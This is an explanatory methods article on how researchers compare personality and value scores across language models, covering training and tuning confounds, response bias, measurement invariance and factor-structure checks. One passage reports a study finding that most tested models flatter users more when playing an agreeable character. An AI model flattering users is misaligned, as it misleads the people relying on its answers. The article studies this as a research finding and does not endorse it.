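# Comparing psychological traits across language models: how to control for training data and tuning

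## What differs between two language models, and what a comparison can attribute

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers turn such programs into chat assistants, and researchers now give the assistants tests that psychologists give to people, such as personality questionnaires, value surveys and decision tasks. The resulting scores differ between models. In this literature, a trait is a stable tendency to respond or act in a certain way across situations, and a trait profile is one model's set of scores on several traits. Neither term implies an inner life. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, assume that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the text of the countless people who wrote the training corpus. Other researchers point to the later training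 that makes a text predictor into an assistant. Comparing two released models seldom shows which of these caused a difference in a given trait.

In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, a typical comparison, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave a 60-item personality questionnaire to six chat models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They put each item to each model at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The models differed on four of five traits, most sharply on agreeableness. The paper attributes the profiles partly to training data and partly to design, especially vocabulary size and the type of attention, the component that relates each word in a text to the others.

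The paper's clusters don't fit that explanation well. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both use grouped-query attention, yet Mistral clustered with Gemma, which uses another kind, while Llama was next to StripedHyena, which uses a third. The limitations section describes the analysis as "neither causal nor claims to be", and the authors ask for controlled experiments, but a hurried reader will still come away with the causal reading.

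Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, for example, also come from different companies, which trained them on different corpora and for different lengths of time. The models use different tokenizers to split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and they differ in architecture and somewhat in size. Each company then tuned its model on its own examples with its own methods, and released it on its own date. If a test runs through a company's service, there may also be a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's message. A single gap in agreeableness can't show which of these nine or ten differences is responsible. The 21 temperature settings give plenty of evidence that these six models differ, but there are only six data points on how attention affects agreeableness, and any feature unique to the most agreeable model will appear to explain its score perfectly.

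Many papers group models by family, meaning the models that one developer releases and that share much of their data and recipe. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) compares twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and reports that Gemini models are 22.9% less likely than GPT models to give a rational answer to questions about preferences. This is a fair description, but it doesn't show which part of the Gemini recipe is responsible. The term "family" also has no fixed definition. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) counts Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct as two families, although Meta made the second by tuning the first. Models in the same family don't always resemble each other, either. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial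 models and found nearly identical profiles for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but clearly different profiles for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite.

Reasoning by elimination is no more reliable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that 9 of 13 models flatter users more when they play an agreeable character. The effect had no clear relation to model size, from which the paper infers that "architecture and training methodology may be more influential than parameter count". But the 13 models also differed in many ways besides size, and those differences could hide a real effect of size. Even if size had no effect, that would not be evidence that architecture did.

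### What the score is

The traits in most of these examples come from the Big Five, which describes human personality along five dimensions. *IROTE* (2025) defines agreeable people as cooperative, compliant and empathetic, and conscientious people as disciplined, organised and responsible. It defines extraversion by sociability and assertiveness, neuroticism by anxiety and emotional instability, and openness by intellectual curiosity.

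An instrument is a questionnaire scale or behavioural task meant to measure one trait. On a questionnaire, the researcher sends the model a statement such as "I am considerate of other people" and asks for a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some items are worded in the opposite direction ("I can be cold to others"), so the researcher replaces the answer x with 6 − x. The trait score is the mean over the items. A model that tends to give high numbers regardless of an item's content shows a response bias. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair, 2026) statistically separates this bias from genuine differences between models.

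A published trait score, such as an agreeableness of 4.1, depends on small decisions about how to collect and score the model's answers. Shao and colleagues sent each item up to five times until they had a usable answer, averaged the items the model had answered, and left a dimension blank only if the model had answered none of its items.

### How developers make a model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely, repeating this trillions of times. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Given a questionnaire item, it may write the next item instead of answering.

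The Allen Institute for AI documented the whole training sequence for one model family in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage with long documents. The team deliberately included instruction examples and written-out reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. So even the Olmo 3 base model was trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, and researchers would be slightly wrong to treat it as a model that no one has yet taught to be helpful.

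Everything after this point is tuning, also called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers that the developer supplies for example prompts. Preference optimisation uses pairs or ratings of answers to make the preferred answers more likely. One such method, DPO, trains the model directly on the pairs. Another, PPO, typically trains a second model to predict the preferences and uses its predictions as a reward. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward can also come from a program that checks whether a sum is correct or an instruction was followed.

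Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can happen at any of these stages. Ettinger and colleagues think the small Qwen 3 models beat theirs on knowledge questions mainly because Alibaba distilled them from its largest model. A distilled model may pick up the original model's traits along with its knowledge, and the two models may come from different companies.

One tuning stage can lower a score that another raises. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model scored 83.9 on a test of following precise instructions after SFT, 80.6 after DPO and 89.0 after reinforcement learning. When the team later extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 with the same data, the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 and a measure of chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1. None of these scores measures a psychological trait, but if the length of one stage can matter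 this much, attributing a difference between models to "tuning" is evidently too coarse.

### The causal diagram

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, drew a diagram of what might produce cognitive biases in models, meaning systematic departures from rational choice. Arrows lead to the observed bias from pretraining, from the tuning data and from the randomness of training. Between pretraining and the observed bias they place a latent one, a disposition that tuning may bring out or cover up. Their outcome is not personality, but the diagram carries over to trait scores with two additions, the tuning method and the test conditions:

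score = f(pretraining, tuning data, tuning method, seed, test conditions)

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Test conditions include the prompt, the language, the temperature and how refusals are handled. Comparing two released models changes every term in the brackets at once.

The diagram also needs a node for the developer. The same company chooses the corpus, the tuning examples, the method and often the system prompt, so arrows run from the developer to nearly all the causes. As a result, models differ in several of these ways at once, and testing more released models helps less than one would hope, because each added model comes with its own corpus and tuning recipe.

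A confound is a factor that differs along with the one under study and could itself produce the result. Shao and colleagues report one in their own work. To test how much the wording of the instructions matters, they ran one wording in April 2026 and another in late June. Companies change their services without much notice. As Shao and colleagues point out, any shift in scores may come from the wording or from updates made in the ten weeks between the runs.

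A mediator lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. Suppose that safety tuning makes a model decline items about feelings. Before tuning, the model scores 5, 5, 4, 4 and 1 on five agreeableness items, for a mean of 3.8. After tuning, it gives the same first four answers but declines the fifth, so the mean over answered items rises to 4.5. The refusal is the mediator here, because tuning raised the score through it and left the other answers unchanged. Such refusals do occur. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) attribute most of one OpenAI model's missing results to explicit safety refusals or requests for more information. A confound always has to be removed, but how to treat a mediator depends on the question. Someone who wants the full effect of tuning on the published score should leave the refusals in. Someone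 who wants to know whether tuning changed the answers should compare only the items that both versions answered.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Shao and colleagues tested every model in Chinese and in English and measured the share of items that never received a usable answer. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share was 31% in Chinese and 45% in English. For Kimi-K2, it was 6% and 34%. A report therefore can't give a single effect of English, and the gap between the two models is 24 points in Chinese but 11 in English.

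Interactions between stages of training are harder to identify, because confounds can produce the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues measured how much the believability of a conclusion affected two models' judgement of valid arguments, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. The two models had received different tuning data, which could explain the whole difference, so the opposite shifts may not reflect an interaction between tuning and the base model. Separating the two explanations requires a crossed design, in which each base model is tuned on each dataset.

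### The question fixes the contrast

A researcher who asks which deployed assistant is more agreeable is comparing products, so the right unit is the endpoint, meaning a named model version behind a company's interface, with its system prompt and default settings, on a given date. The researcher doesn't need to match anything about training, because a buyer gets the whole product, but does need to report the test conditions. Shao and colleagues give the exact model identifiers, the testing dates and the content of the system message, and they left temperature at each service's default. The date matters because default personality can change between releases. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares successive releases within several families and finds that the default personality is less stable in some families than in others, with ChatGPT changing notably even between releases close together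 in time.

Testing whether tuning raises agreeableness requires comparing a base model with the tuned model made from it. The unit of comparison is then the checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Fedorinina and colleagues tested 22 tuned models and no base models. Eighteen of the 22 had raised scores on a scale designed to detect people who present themselves too favorably. They interpret this as an effect of alignment, the part of tuning that aims at safe and helpful conduct. That may well be right, but without base models the study can't rule out that the scores come from pretraining text or from the way the scale works on any language model.

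Identifying the base model that a tuned model came from takes care. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation, compares 21 released checkpoints, with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" version from each of seven lines of descent. The InternLM2 line has two candidate base models, and *Coopshift* uses the one that the developer's documentation names as the parent, because the other had received extra pretraining. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) works with similar chains of checkpoints and records the exact snapshot of each, so that a later unannounced replacement of the files cannot change the comparison. In *Coopshift*, "aligned" means DPO in four of the lines and some form of reinforcement learning in the other three. Comparisons within a line are sound, but using the panel to rank DPO against reinforcement learning would mix the effect of the method with the differences between OLMo,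 SmolLM2, Zephyr and Tülu and the three other models.

"Does this dataset raise agreeableness?" is narrower again, and the unit is the training run. The researcher takes one base model, tunes one copy on the dataset in question and another on a comparison dataset, keeps the method the same, and repeats both with several seeds. With one run per dataset, dataset and seed are confounded. Itzhak and colleagues used three seeds and found that bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. They also compared the average of their runs with the developers' original tuned models, which had started from the same base models and the same sources of tuning data. Across the biases the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The paper takes this as evidence that the patterns largely survive. It is also a warning, since a correlation of 0.5 leaves about three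 quarters of the variance unshared between what were meant to be copies. (Seeds are only part of the reason: the replications used a cheaper tuning method, and for T5 a smaller sample of the data.)

The unit also determines the sample size. Giving one endpoint the same questionnaire a hundred times produces a precise score for that endpoint alone. For a claim about tuning in general, the sample size is the number of separate base models, which is seven in the *Coopshift* panel, or fewer if some of them share ancestors.

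### Four levels of access

How much of the diagram a researcher can hold still depends on what the developer has released.

With a closed endpoint, the researcher controls little more than the user's message and a few settings. The strongest claim the results can support is descriptive, namely that one service scored higher than another on certain dates and with certain instructions. Shao and colleagues limit themselves to this kind of claim. They find differences between models from Chinese and international providers, with three models in one group and six in the other, but do not treat origin as a cause. Developers are unlikely to disclose enough to support a stronger claim. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

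Open weights let anyone download the finished model. A researcher can then fix the system prompt and the exact version, and read off the probability of each answer option instead of sampling answers. If the developer has also released the base model, the researcher can make the stronger claim that the developer's work between these two checkpoints changed the score by a specific amount. Often the base model isn't released. Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size when Olmo 3 appeared, came without one. Developers are also usually vague about what they did between the checkpoints. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements on pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 requirements, and none gave an adequate breakdown of the corpus by subject domain.

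The next level adds the training data and the intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 is at this level, and so are more recent releases. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints from every major stage, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes its SFT examples and preference pairs. A researcher can now identify the stage at which a score changed and read the data used in that stage. All 14 fully open releases in Islam and Zaman's audit made their data available in a form that others could reproduce, but only three adequately documented the data's make-up by domain, so a researcher who wants to know how much of a corpus is fiction or forum posts may have to measure it. The dataset and the training method also change together from one stage to the next, so a jump in agreeableness during DPO could come from the preference pairs or from DPO itself.

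Researchers can eliminate confounding from the developer's choices only by training the models themselves. They decide which copy gets which data and change nothing else, so they can claim that the data caused the difference, though only for the base models and methods in the experiment. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) takes this approach. It compares the Big Five scores of model variants with different linguistic profiles to those of the base model, and describes an agreeableness score of 3.14 as high and a conscientiousness score of 2.93 as low. Whether gaps of that size are meaningful depends on how much the scores would change with a new random seed.

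Cost limits controlled comparisons, mainly at the pretraining stage. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that making Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates, and 47 of those days went on the base model. A university group can afford to tune an existing base model but mostly cannot afford to pretrain the same model on two different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues call "costly and unrealistic". They instead varied pretraining by swapping one finished base model, OLMo-7B, for another, T5-11B. Those two differ in corpus, architecture and size, so if a score changes with the base model, the cause lies somewhere in the base model, but the experiment cannot show whether it is the training text.

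## Checking that the instrument measures the same trait in every model

Suppose a researcher runs a controlled experiment with two copies of one base model, each tuned on a different dataset, and the first copy scores 0.6 points higher on agreeableness. The experiment shows that the data caused the difference in scores, but the first copy may not be more agreeable, because its dataset may only have taught it to prefer high numbers. If so, it would also score higher on a hostility scale where a higher number meant more hostility on every item. Matching the models more closely can't fix this, because the mistake is in treating the score as a measure of the trait. Researchers should therefore check the instrument before they match models or start training runs.

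### Measurement invariance

The condition the instrument has to meet is measurement invariance: it must relate to the trait in the same way in every group compared. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write the condition as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where x stands for the answers, w for the respondent's level of the trait, v for the group, and F for the distribution of answers. Once we know how extraverted someone is, learning that they come from Boston or San Francisco should tell us nothing more about how they will answer. Psychologists routinely test this before they carry a questionnaire from one country to another.

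The usual test assumes that the answer to an item equals an intercept, plus a loading times the trait, plus noise. The loading is how strongly answers to that item follow the trait, and the intercept is the fixed part of the answer that doesn't depend on the trait. Researchers fit this equation in all groups at once and, step by step, require more of its parts to be equal across groups. Equal loadings give metric invariance, and equal loadings and intercepts give scalar invariance. A stricter form also requires equal noise variance.

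Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. If every intercept is half a point higher in one group, that group will score half a point higher even if the trait is the same in both. Metric invariance alone doesn't rule this out, but it is enough for testing whether the trait relates to something else in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025), a later paper from Sühr's group, treats invariance as a necessary condition for any valid comparison between populations. It also acknowledges that a failed test can't prove that models lack personality. The test can only show whether the human account of personality explains models' answers as well as it explains people's.

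To apply this to language models, researchers must decide what counts as a respondent. Estimating loadings takes many respondents per group, but a model in its default state gives only one set of answers, or near copies of it. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual or a population, and find that earlier studies had not agreed on an answer. Some researchers treat each model as one person in a large panel. Others add many invented personas (short descriptions of a fictional person) before the questions and treat the resulting answers as coming from a population within one model. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether personality tests work on models comes from this choice.

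### Separating the trait from the response bias

The most thorough study of the first kind is Meyer, Garcia and Wulff's *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). They tested 56 tuned models, 46 with open weights and 10 proprietary, on 29 instruments. Five of these are the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality inventory. The other 24 measure willingness to take risks, through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, they had answers from 20,993 people to the personality inventory and from 1,507 people to the risk instruments.

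Their method depends on keying. Agreement with a forward-keyed item ("I worry about things") indicates more of the trait, here neuroticism, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item ("I keep my cool") indicates less. A respondent's answer x to an item is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The last term, b, is the response bias, which is positive if the model tends to choose high numbers and negative if it tends to choose low ones. In invariance terms, b shifts all of a model's intercepts at once.

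Averaging over items removes most of the noise. The mean answer to forward items is then F = θ + b, and the mean raw answer to reverse items is R = 2m − θ + b. The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias enters with the same sign, so we can solve for both:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Take two invented models and an agreeableness scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3.

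| | Forward mean | Reverse mean, before recoding | Trait θ | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | +0.9 |
| Model B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 | −0.1 |

Model A tends to agree both that it is considerate and that it can be cold. A researcher who used only forward items, where agreement raises the score, would rank A 0.8 points above Model B. Balanced scoring, which also includes reversed items, puts B ahead by 0.2 points.

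Most questionnaires fall between these two cases. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed and the researcher recodes them in the usual way, the score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. With 30% reverse-keyed items, A scores 3.66 and B scores 3.46. At 40% they tie, and above that B scores higher. A researcher could therefore determine which model scores higher through the choice of items, without changing any answers.

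To find out how closely real models resemble Model A, Meyer and colleagues computed, for each trait, the correlation between forward and reverse means across respondents, which can run from −1 to +1. The correlation is negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward means have low reverse means, and positive when they differ mainly in bias, because both means rise and fall together. The correlations ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism among people, and from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion among models.

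If ρ is that correlation, the share of variation due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 81% to 90% in models and 9% to 16% in people.

The result held when Meyer and colleagues tested several other explanations. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, but removing them lowered the correlations only to between +0.55 and +0.74. Reverse items often contain "not", which language models handle badly, but restricting the analysis to reverse items without a negation changed the correlations by no more than 0.08.

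The 81–90% is the share of bias in the sum of trait variance and bias variance, not the share of a published trait score that is bias. How much of the bias reaches the score depends on the balance of forward and reverse items. The neuroticism scale in this inventory has 33 forward and 27 reverse items, so 1 − 2p is 0.1 and only a tenth of a model's bias enters its score. By the equation, bias accounts for about 5% of the differences between models' neuroticism scores, whereas it would account for about 84% on a scale with only forward items. The finding is therefore less damaging to comparisons that used well-balanced questionnaires than the paper's title suggests. The greater problem for those comparisons is that little trait variation remains once the bias has cancelled out, with models bunched near the midpoint of every trait.

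A score near the midpoint is ambiguous. A model that answers 4 to every item gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of +1. That estimate looks like moderate agreeableness but contains no information about the trait. Balancing also doesn't remove every distortion. A model that describes itself favourably will agree with "I am considerate" and disagree with "I can be cold", just as an agreeable one would, and these answers raise its trait estimate. Meyer and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing social desirability, the tendency to answer in a way that looks good, from response bias.

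### The direction of the bias

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, a readiness to agree with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in human surveys. An early study of models, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), altered survey questions in ways known to affect people and found no consistent pattern. Sühr and colleagues did find acquiescence when they gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They subtracted the recoded mean of the reverse items from the mean of the forward items, which gives twice the b of the equation above. People average close to zero on this measure, while the three models scored between 0.6 and 1.5. Even GPT-4, the least affected, scored higher than 89% of the human sample of about a million.

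In the larger panel of 56 models, some lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Sühr and colleagues raise the possibility that tuning produces agreement because the people who rate answers may prefer a model that agrees with them, but this explanation looks incomplete given the models that lean low. Subtracting the same correction from every model would make some scores worse, so a researcher has to estimate b separately for each model and each kind of instrument. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within one inventory or type of instrument, and less stable between questionnaires and tasks, so researchers can't use a bias measured on a personality test to correct scores on a lottery task. Choosing larger models doesn't solve the problem either, because the bias declines only weakly with size.

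### Why high consistency can mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's α, which measures how closely the items on a scale vary together. For k items with an average correlation of r, α equals kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Psychologists usually consider 0.7 acceptable and 0.9 good. The reasoning is that items probably reflect the same thing if they vary together, but a response bias also makes them vary together.

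Meyer and colleagues plotted the average correlation between items against the share of reverse-keyed items for all 29 instruments. In models the two correlated at −0.95, so keying alone almost determined how consistent an instrument appeared. In people the correlation was −0.41. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, and α ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average correlation dropped to around zero, and α fell as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task.

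The response equation explains the drop. After recoding, the covariance between two items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if they have the same keying, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they have opposite keying. The minus sign arises because recoding gives the bias opposite signs in the two items. On a balanced scale the bias terms nearly cancel, which leaves the trait variance, and these models had hardly any. α can even fall below zero because a balanced ten-item scale has 25 pairs with opposite keying and 20 with the same keying, so slightly more bias variance is subtracted than added.

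The pattern held across ten ways of asking the questions, with the correlation staying between −0.83 and −0.95. The variations included showing or hiding earlier items, generating answers or reading the probabilities of the options, and reversing the order of the options. An α of 0.9 on a scale without reverse-scored items is therefore weak evidence for a trait in a language model, even though it would look good in a human study.

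Behavioural tasks have this problem too. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will consistently appear risk-seeking. Human participants in the risk battery saw the lotteries in a random arrangement, but the models saw them in a fixed one. In another task, which describes gambles in words, the position of the risky option varied with whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a preference for a position and a reaction to losses would look the same.

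Meyer and colleagues also scored each model twice, once from forward items and once from reverse items, on the instruments that had enough of both. The average human profile barely changed between the two scorings, but the models' profiles did. The gap was on average about twice as large for open-weight models as for proprietary ones, and larger for risk than for personality. Even the leading proprietary models' profiles differed noticeably between forward and reverse items.

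### Whether the five traits stay separate

A keying check covers only one scale at a time, but a Big Five questionnaire also relies on its items forming five groups, with agreeableness items correlating with one another and only weakly with extraversion items. Factor analysis tests this grouping by looking for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among many items. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which dimension and measures how well the data fit.

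Sühr and colleagues gave the same three chat models the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 with 100 personas and found no clean five-part structure under any form of prompting. They measured fit with the comparative fit index, for which psychologists usually want at least 0.95. With one dimension per trait, GPT-4 reached 0.78 when it could see its earlier answers, about the same as the 0.79 for people. When they split each trait into the three narrower parts the inventory's designers had intended, human fit rose to 0.90 while GPT-4's fell to 0.55. When they added a dimension for the general tendency to agree, the human data fitted acceptably or nearly so, but the model data produced no solution. Llama 2 had an average α of 0.94 but a fit of 0.49. Because no model's answers fitted even on their own, they did not test whether loadings or intercepts were equal across models.

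That result came from three models from 2023. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed whether the items of five Big Five inventories made sense for a language model. The original items did not pass, but items adapted to language models could pass. They then gave all 244 models the inventory that had done best in this assessment. Differences between models accounted for 3% of the total variance in scores, and four of the five traits were so highly correlated (0.92 or more) that they were effectively a single trait.

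Two measures that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance. A paper reporting that one model is more agreeable, more conscientious and more open than another may therefore be reporting the same difference three times. It is uncertain what the merged dimension is, but it could plausibly be social desirability, because a model tuned to make a good impression would score higher on several traits at once. Consistent with this, Zierahn and colleagues found that tuned models shifted in the desirable direction, and Fedorinina and colleagues found raised scores for favourable self-presentation in most of their tuned models.

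The 3% figure is harder to interpret. It doesn't replicate Meyer and colleagues' result, because they left noise out of their denominator, while Zierahn and colleagues divide by all the variance in scores. It could mean that the inventory is insensitive to real differences between models, or that the models are in fact much alike in these respects. The collapse of four traits into one is a reason to suspect the inventory. *Personality Without Persons?* also leans toward that explanation, and *LLMs Aren’t Human* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, argues on conceptual grounds that models' test responses fully meet none of six defining characteristics of personality.

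Models do have some stable differences, which Kriegmair and Wulff found by using word ratings instead of questionnaires. They had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing, concrete or moral a word is, five times per scale. Because every model rated every word, they could write each rating as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the word, an effect of the model, an effect specific to that model and word, and noise. A model's general tendency to give high ratings changes only the model effect. The effect specific to a model and word accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's word-specific effects on one scale were also easier to predict from its own effects on the other 13 scales than from those of other models.

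So models differ in ways that a preference for high numbers can't explain. It's less clear whether these differences are traits, since an unusual opinion about the word "ladder" doesn't obviously imply a tendency to behave in any particular way. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict behaviour.

### Reliable scores across personas

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Using a demanding set of tests, they concluded that some models give reliable and valid personality scores under specific prompts, and that the evidence is stronger for larger and tuned models. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

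The researchers simulated 1,250 respondents with each of 18 models by varying the prompt. Each prompt began with one of 50 short self-descriptions, containing lines such as "I like to remodel homes", and used one of five ways of introducing an item and one of five ways of presenting the answer scale. Every simulated respondent took two Big Five questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO-300 and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 other scales measuring things related to personality in people, such as aggression and creativity.

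A model's scores had to pass three kinds of test besides reliability. For convergent validity, scores for the same trait, such as extraversion, had to correlate at 0.60 or more across the two questionnaires. For discriminant validity, that correlation had to exceed the trait's correlations with the other four traits by an average of at least 0.40. For criterion validity, the scores had to be related to the 11 outside scales as they are in people, so that higher agreeableness, for instance, went with lower aggression.

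Two tuned models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, had an average convergent correlation of 0.90. The correlations were close to zero for the base versions of Llama 2 and about 0.8 for the two larger chat versions. The discriminant test was harder to pass, and only 5 of the 12 tuned models had an average gap of 0.40 or more. Still, a response bias alone is unlikely to have produced the best models' results, since it wouldn't easily separate extraversion from agreeableness or make scores on one scale rise as scores on an aggression scale fall.

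The same kind of questionnaire can work here and fail in a panel of 56 models because all the correlations in this study are between personas inside one model. If a model has a response bias of +0.9 under every persona, the bias raises the mean answer to every item but doesn't change the correlations, so it doesn't affect the convergent and discriminant results. Similarly, two bathroom scales can each track changes in a person's weight accurately through a year of dieting even if one reads three kilos heavy. Neither scale's record would reveal the fault, but nobody should use the two scales to decide which of two people is heavier.

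The persona evidence supports claims about what a model can do when instructed. Someone who wants GPT-4o to play an outgoing character, or to stand in for a range of survey respondents, has some reason to expect coherent answers across questionnaires. But the evidence doesn't directly support the claim that GPT-4o is by default more outgoing than Llama 2-Chat. That claim needs evidence from comparisons between models in their default state, such as those of Meyer and colleagues and Zierahn and colleagues. Their results don't show that a prompted persona is unreliable, so the same inventory can be sound for measuring prompted personas and unsound for comparing models' defaults.

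Some disagreement remains, because Sühr and colleagues also used personas and got poor results. They suggest that the PaLM models may have done better because the 300-item questionnaire works better on models than their own 60-item one, or because PaLM is better at imitating the spread of human personalities. But both studies included Llama 2-Chat 70B and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. The two groups also used different tests. Serapio-García and colleagues judged conventional factor analysis inappropriate for their data, partly because reusing 50 descriptions in many combinations doesn't create 1,250 independent individuals. In an exploratory analysis, more than 72% of items fell under the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did so for Llama 2-Chat 7B and the tuned Mixtral model.

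Convergence is also hard to interpret in a language model. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the abilities behind reading comprehension also help models relate personality to emotion and behaviour. If so, a model's scores may converge partly because it knows that "talkative" and "the life of the party" describe the same sort of person. That knowledge is enough for playing a part consistently, but comparing default traits requires more evidence than convergence.

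### Checks to run, and what to do when one fails

Researchers can run most of the checks using only the answers they would collect anyway, as long as they save the answer to each item before recoding it.

The first check is whether the items make sense for a language model. "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life, so a model's answer may have little to do with sociability. Researchers can adapt such items, as Zierahn and colleagues did, and give every model the same adapted version, but the scores can then no longer be compared with human norms. Adapted wording may also match less of the models' training text, which matters because *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found contamination from popular inventories in a majority of models.

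The next check is how much each model's answers vary. A model that gives the same number for every item has no trait score, so its entry in the results table should be blank, even though recoding and averaging its answers would produce a plausible 3.0.

For the remaining models, researchers should count the reverse-keyed items and compute F, R, θ and b separately for each model and trait. If the keying is uneven, they should average the forward mean and the recoded reverse mean with equal weight. Under the response equation, this cancels the bias whatever the proportion of forward to reverse items, as long as there are several of both kinds. Publishing b next to θ lets readers see how much correction was needed.

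The next step is to rank the models twice, once by forward items alone and once by reverse items alone. If the two rankings agree, bias is unlikely to have created the order. If they disagree, as they do for Models A and B, the conclusion depends on the assumption that the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item. For example, Model A's means of 4.2 and 3.6 would also result from a trait of 3.6 with a bias of 0.6 on forward items and 1.2 on reverse items, which would put Model A ahead of Model B after all. With a gap of only 0.2 in the balanced scores, it is sensible to report that the instrument can't order these two models.

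An instrument without reverse items can't pass this check, and no statistical treatment of its answers will separate trait from bias. The researcher has to write reversed items or choose another instrument. The equivalent in a behavioural task is to swap the labels and positions of the options on half the trials, independently of the trial's other features. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier remedy for questionnaires, reversing the answer scale on half the items without changing the wording, but they describe it as untested. Reversing the scale on all the items didn't help.

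A large panel also allows researchers to calculate the forward–reverse correlation across models. A positive value suggests that differences in bias outweigh differences in trait. This correlation is too imprecise to use in small panels. With six models, a correlation of +0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to +0.9, so a study of that size has to rely on the separate estimates for each model. Cronbach's α is worth reporting only for a balanced set of items. If it was high before balancing and drops sharply afterwards, the items had little in common except the bias, and the researcher shouldn't publish their average as a trait score.

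Testing the factor structure requires more data. In a panel study the models themselves are the respondents, and a few dozen are too few for a 60-item questionnaire. The alternative is to run a varied set of personas through each model, check that the expected structure fits within each one, and only then test whether loadings and intercepts are equal across models. The consequences depend on where the test fails:

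- If the structure doesn't fit within a model, the researcher should drop the trait labels for that model and report answers to individual items.
- If the loadings differ between models, the scores have different meanings and no comparison of them is valid.
- If the loadings match and a few intercepts differ, the researcher can remove those items and see whether the ranking survives.
- If several traits correlate above 0.9, one general score is more honest than four separate findings.

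An instrument that passes the test with personas may still fail in the models' default state, because the test never included the prompt that produces the default answers. Comparing the results with those from a second instrument in a different format helps show whether both put the models in the same order. Even if two questionnaires agree, the models may not behave the way they answer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between answers and behavior even for an instrument written specifically for language models.

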